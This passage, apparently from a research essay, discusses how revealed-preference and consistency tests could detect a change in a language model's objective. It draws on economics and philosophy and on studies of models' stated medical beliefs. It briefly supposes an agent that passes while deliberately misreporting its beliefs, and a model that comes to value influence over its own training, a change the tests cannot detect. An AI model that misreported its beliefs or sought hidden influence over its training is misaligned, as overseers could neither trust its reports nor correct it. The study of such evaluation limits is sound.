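The pattern in the third row is the strongest evidence of a change of objective, but the comparison can't identify the cause. The new version may weigh the goods differently, but it may also have different beliefs about them, follow the instructions more literally or favour the option listed first. With enough repetitions, the direct comparison will detect differences too small to matter, so the size of a difference is as important as its p-value.

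For estimated utilities, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* similarly recommends checking consistency before estimating any parameter, such as risk aversion. If a version fails those checks, a shift in the estimate has no clear meaning.

### Can choices be inconsistent in themselves?

The buyer who shows off by always taking more of whichever good is more expensive illustrates an old objection to consistency tests. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This buyer's purchases contradict each other only if we assume that buyers care about quantities and not about prices.

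Norms of behaviour cause similar problems. A polite guest may take an apple from a bowl of two but leave the apple in a bowl of one. Someone who recorded the options as "apple" and "no apple" would see a preference reversal.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond by building the norm into the theory. Under their "norm-conditional rationalizability", a choice only has to be the best of the options that the norm allows. The guest's choices can then be rationalized, but this helps a test only if the researcher knows the norm from a source other than the choices. Otherwise, the researcher could explain any choice by inferring a norm that forbids every other option.

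Sen's argument is convincing against the idea that a GARP failure is irrational in itself, but it is weaker against GARP as a test of a stated hypothesis. The hypothesis in Afriat's theorem is that the person maximizes a fixed, locally nonsatiated utility over the listed goods, and a GARP failure shows that this is false. The show-off has no such utility, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the show-off's aims had changed.

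### Is a preference anything more than a pattern of choice?

Philosophers also disagree about what a preference is. Daniel Hausman holds that it is an evaluation, which Thoma (2021) explains in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* as follows: a person prefers one option to another if they judge it better, taking all relevant considerations into account. On this view, people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences, so a choice reveals a person's preference only to someone who knows their beliefs.

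*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives an example that applies equally to choices over time. A vegetarian orders falafel, believing that it contains no meat. If that belief changed, the order would change too, even though the preference for vegetarian food stayed the same. In another example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will probably predict Sam's next choice wrongly.

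Thoma defends the opposing view, still common in economics, that preferences in economic models just describe what people choose or would choose. An economist can then ignore the psychology behind the choices. The same theory covers choices made by deliberation, habit or impulse, and researchers have applied it to rats and pigeons. It would also apply to a language model without anyone having to decide whether the model has desires.

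But Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter in one place, the description of the options. According to Beck, Thoma proposes that the description must agree with what the chooser believes about the options and must include any perceived feature that affects the choice. Falafel that the diner believes is vegetarian is then a different option from falafel that the diner believes contains meat. Thoma warns that without such descriptions, a change of belief will look like inconsistent choice.

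The two sides therefore agree about a pooled failure more than their theories suggest. If beliefs may have changed, neither would infer a change of preference from the failure alone. Hausman would say that the researcher had left out the beliefs, and Thoma that the researcher had counted two different options as one. They disagree only after the researcher has accounted for beliefs. If the chooser still picks differently between correctly described options, then on Thoma's view its preferences have, by definition, changed. On Hausman's view, the new choices are evidence that its evaluations have changed, and other evidence could outweigh them.

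Beck objects that Thoma's second condition tacitly relies on preferences. A feature affects someone's choices because the person cares about it, so a researcher who looks for such features is already investigating what the person cares about. This seems right, and it creates a practical difficulty, because someone who wants to avoid a pooled failure can always find another feature to add to the descriptions of the options. If the date counts as part of the option, "falafel in March" and "falafel in September" are different goods, and no choices made in different months can conflict. Researchers should therefore fix the descriptions before they see the choices they want to test.

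### Do a model's stated beliefs explain its choices?

One way to control for beliefs is to ask the chooser about them. If both versions of a model give the same answers but choose differently, a change of objective becomes more plausible. This inference holds only if the stated beliefs are the ones that guided the choices.

Yamin and colleagues tested this on four kinds of medical case: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They used the same four model configurations and three possible decisions as in their study of steering, and again had the models estimate the probability of disease in a separate conversation. With 200 cases per task and five repetitions, they checked two conditions that don't require knowing how the model weighs different mistakes.

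The first condition is that the stated probability contains everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. For example, suppose a model gives a group of patients the same 30% chance of disease. If those it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than those in whom it ruled out the disease, its decisions used information that its stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this condition.

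The failures were mostly small. To measure them, the researchers predicted who was ill, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from that probability and the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5–6% for the two GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1. For some tasks, it didn't reduce the error at all.

The other condition is that a higher stated probability moves the model towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. The results clearly satisfied it in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in one, Llama on the fever cases. In the remaining six, the data were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way.

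Yamin and colleagues prove that, apart from a technicality, data that meet both conditions could have come from a nearly rational agent that held the stated beliefs. The proof requires the agent's utility to depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If utility could also depend on the description of the case, a utility that rewarded whatever the model did would fit any set of choices. Even with this restriction, they describe a pass as "closer to failing to falsify" the stated belief than to proving it. They also note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

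These results make stated beliefs useful but incomplete evidence for comparing versions of a model. Suppose both versions report a 10% risk that a patient has a disease, but the old one defers and the new one rules the disease out. The new version may give less weight to the harm of a missed diagnosis. Or it may have drawn a more confident conclusion from the same symptoms without reporting it. The second explanation is harder to dismiss for a model like Llama than for GPT-5.

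A model may also fail to act on information it has. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models moving around simple maps described in text. They estimated beliefs from the models' reports and internal activations, and estimated the values of actions with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The models often represented information about the map and about which actions were valuable more reliably than they acted on it. An update that closed this gap would change a model's choices but not its objective. The study's measurements don't show what causes each failure.

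### Diagnostic or evidence of an objective?

Researchers disagree about how much to infer from a language model's consistent choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends treating GARP results as "diagnostics of a trained system" and not as evidence of a stable utility function in the sense of welfare economics. It says the tests are useful because they turn vague claims about alignment into restrictions that data can refute. But it notes that the classical theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets. With a language model, a prompt replaces the budget and generated text replaces the bundle.

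Mazeika and colleagues instead treat coherent choices as a sign that larger models have value systems of their own. Andrews considers the strength of that finding contested because Ajayi and colleagues later found incoherence. He still regards consistency checks as a natural first step. If a model passes, researchers can then examine the whole set of beliefs and utilities that would explain its choices. He also stresses that passing does not show whether those utilities are good.

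Beck's argument about people gives a philosophical reason for taking coherence seriously. We can infer very little from one choice about what produced it. We can infer more when a utility function accounts for many choices, because that excludes every mechanism that could have produced only some of them. This reasoning applies whatever the mechanism is made of, so it doesn't depend on language models thinking as people do.

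A pass rules out more explanations when the choices are more varied. GPT-3.5 could have gotten its near-perfect scores in 2023 by following a simple rule for dividing points, and its choices became less consistent when the prices were reworded. If a model passed across different wordings, goods and numbers of options, far fewer such rules could explain its choices. The evidence for a stable utility would be stronger still if a utility fitted to some of those choices predicted the others.

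The survey's caution is justified for the budget experiments published so far, most of which used two goods and few wordings, but it is easy to overstate as a general principle. Utility in welfare economics measures how well off someone is, and choices alone don't establish that for people either. Detecting a change of objective depends on prediction, and an objective could reliably predict a model's behaviour even if achieving it didn't make the model better off.

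### Objectives outside the test

A utility that predicts choices well in one setting may still leave out something important. In an example that Beck adapts from Thoma, a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. Someone who observed her only on ordinary days would conclude that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion would fit every observation but wrongly predict that she would drink coffee before her next important meeting.

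The same can happen with a change of objective. Suppose a model's utility is

U = f(x₁, x₂) + k·z,

where x₁ and x₂ are amounts of meat and tomatoes, and z is something that the test never offers, such as influence over the model's own training. The number k measures how much the model cares about it. When z is the same for every option, k·z adds the same amount to each of them and can't affect the choice. Training could raise k from 0 to 100, and the model would still divide its budget between meat and tomatoes exactly as before. It would pass the pooled test, and the direct comparison would find no difference on any budget. To detect the change, a researcher would have to offer choices in which z varies.
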